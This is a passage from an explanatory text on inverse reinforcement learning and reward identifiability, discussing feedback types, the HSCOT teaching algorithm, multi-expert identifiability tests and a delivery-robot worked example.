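The order changes when data is limited. In a small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues drew between one and 20 random pieces of each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest volume for every number of pieces, because each one contrasts the chosen action with all the alternatives in every state along the way. Comparisons came close from about 15 pieces on, while corrections and stops levelled off at much larger volumes. The paper's volume curves show comparisons only catching up with demonstrations,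 although its text describes them as overtaking.

*MAVRL* (2026) shows where in a grid each kind of feedback leaves the reward uncertain. Demonstrations determined the reward well along the expert's path but poorly elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to high reward estimates for squares that trajectories merely passed through often. Ratings located the goal, and stops marked the dangerous areas. A model trained on all four learned a reward close to the true one.

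### What one environment can't show

Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources have similar ambiguity within a single environment, and suggest using several environments. According to Larian and colleagues, a second environment helps if it allows a difference in feature totals between trajectories that isn't a weighted sum of the differences possible in the first. Some wrong reward then fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

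The delivery robot's building has this problem. Both of its routes use 5% of the battery per minute, so a delivery that takes t minutes arrives with a charge of 0.95 − 0.05t. If every delivery follows this rule, the weights (7.9, −1.1, −4, 0) and (6, −1, −4, 2) give each delivery the same return, so no feedback from this building can show whether the robot's reward depends on its battery charge.

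Suppose another building offers a steep ramp that takes 4.5 minutes and leaves 40% of the charge, and a level route that takes 5 minutes and leaves 70%. The robot that cares about its battery takes the level route, which it scores at 2.4 against 2.3 for the ramp. The other robot takes the ramp, since it scores the ramp at 2.95 and the level route at 2.4.

HSCOT, an algorithm by Larian and colleagues, uses such differences to choose what to teach. It lists every distinct constraint that the training environments can produce, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered. It chooses pieces of feedback within those environments the same way.

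They tested HSCOT on 50 ordinary grids and 50 grids with lava, holding out ten of each, and compared it with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. With HSCOT, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in the held-out ordinary grids and nearly optimal behaviour in the lava grids, whichever kind of feedback it used. Random feedback did worse in both. HSCOT also used slightly fewer environments, 4.9 on average against 6.2 for demonstrations, so its advantage came from choosing better environments and feedback.

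Stops were the weakest kind of feedback for HSCOT in the lava grids, where they required 12 environments on average. But when feedback was chosen at random in those grids, stops did better than comparisons. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava.

HSCOT needs a teacher who already knows the true reward and makes no mistakes. Someone checking an unknown reward can't choose questions this well, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what good choices can achieve.

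### Recovering a reward up to a constant

Behaviour in several environments can sometimes identify the whole reward, even without a list of features. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. The strength of the bonus is λ, and the verifier knows it. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward explains this behaviour and gives each state the value v(s):

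r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)].

One expert's behaviour therefore leaves one free number per state. This is the freedom of potential shaping again, with −v as the potential.

A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose λ = 1 and a robot chooses between charging and delivering. Compared with delivering, charging changes its immediate reward by a and its reward one step later by b, after which the task ends. The log-odds of charging are then a + γb. If a robot with γ = 0.9 has log-odds of 0.8, the verifier can't distinguish a = 0.8, b = 0 from a = −1, b = 2. If a second robot with the same reward and γ = 0.5 is indifferent, then a + 0.5b = 0, and only a = −1, b = 2 fits both robots.

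In longer tasks, the value of each state also depends on the discount factor, so the verifier has to solve for both experts' values at once. Cao and colleagues show that two experts determine the reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the matrices

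I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ

side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and stack the results for all actions. With n states, the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factors differ, the condition is that the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked, have rank n − 1. In other words, the actions must have sufficiently varied effects on the next state.

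The test always fails if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. A robot that earns an extra point whenever the sun shines behaves the same as one that doesn't, so observing any number of experts cannot distinguish the two rewards. Knowing the reward's features can help. An investment model with 400 states failed the test because its rank was 552 and the test required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the weights were exactly identifiable.

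Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less information than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with random wind, they never identified the reward, but after they had observed four experts under different winds, further experts added no information. The learned reward then produced the right policy under a new wind.

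These results assume that the verifier knows the experts' exact action probabilities. Cao and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can have large effects when the equations are close to failing the test. This happened in the two-state example from the previous section, where a reversed reward explained both experts almost perfectly. Errors in the transition probabilities matter too. If each estimated transition matrix is within 0.01 of the truth, with four actions and discount factors of 0.9, Rolland and colleagues' bound requires the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed about 0.025.

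Someone still has to decide which environments to use. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose them from a fixed set to minimize the number of demonstrations needed.

### Naming the uncertain feature

A person who corrects a robot's path usually changes several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this by letting the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can account for the correction. Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure of.

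Their model gives each feature its own attention level βᵢ, and the demonstrations depend only on the products βᵢwᵢ. When a product is near zero, the demonstrations don't show whether βᵢ or wᵢ is small, which is the ambiguity in the coffee-cup example. To find such features, the system measures how much each one varies across demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter. A language model screens out features that are irrelevant to the task.

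The robot names a feature and then asks for more demonstrations. The learning algorithm uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the other features.

Each participant taught the robot in all three conditions (no explanation, current path shown first, feature named), in a balanced order. The feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to a laptop in the other. Participants knew all four goals of the task from the start.

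The learned reward improved by 0.021 only when the robot named the feature, but this was also the only condition in which the algorithm weighted the new demonstrations differently. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the algorithm information about which feature the new demonstrations were about. The explanation still matters, because without it there would be no good reason to assume that people were attending to that feature.

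The explanation had little effect on how far people kept the robot from the named object on average:

| | No explanation | Current path | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance score, person | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| Mean distance score, laptop | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Standard deviation, person | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Standard deviation, laptop | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

Differences between participants grew much more. Merker and colleagues explain that some people took the message as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far from the object as they could. A question such as "should I stay further from the laptop, even if the trip takes longer?" would have covered both the direction and the trade-off.

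### The costs of combining

Naming a feature didn't make teaching noticeably easier. Participants' workload ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions. Five participants preferred the named feature, five preferred the robot's current path, and two preferred no explanation. Merker and colleagues expect that naming a feature would reduce the number of demonstrations people need to give in practice, but they didn't test this.

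Each additional answer also adds a chance of error, and a single wrong answer can exclude the true reward. If eight answers are each correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight will be correct only 66% of the time. A verifier who expects errors should therefore treat the answers as evidence for or against each reward, not as strict constraints.

Combining more kinds of feedback doesn't guarantee a better reward either. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of similar situations, and trained a separate reward model on each. Averaging the six models matched the best single model in one simulated walking task, but did no better than the average single model in another. The kinds of feedback also differed in how well they withstood noise.

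Averaging differs from keeping only the rewards that fit all the feedback, because the average of two rewards that fit may not fit itself. For example, the rewards (6, −1, −4, 2) and (6, −1, 4, 2) have the same absolute attributions, but their average has a startle weight of zero, which contradicts those attributions. The disappointing result is therefore stronger evidence against averaging than against combining feedback.

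Combining formats also works only if they all describe the same reward. Suppose a company updates its robot between two requests, changing the weights from (6, −1, 4, 2) to (3, −1, −2, 1). A verifier who takes the absolute attributions from the old version and the signs from the new version gets (6, −1, −4, 2). These weights pass the three-question test, but both real versions fail it because neither would wait three minutes to avoid startling someone.

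Such a mismatch is obvious when no reward fits all the answers. Here the answers are consistent with each other, so the verifier needs a redundant question to detect it. For example, the verifier could ask for the total reward of a one-minute delivery that startles one person and ends with a full charge. The combined weights predict 3, while the old version would report 11 and the new one 1.
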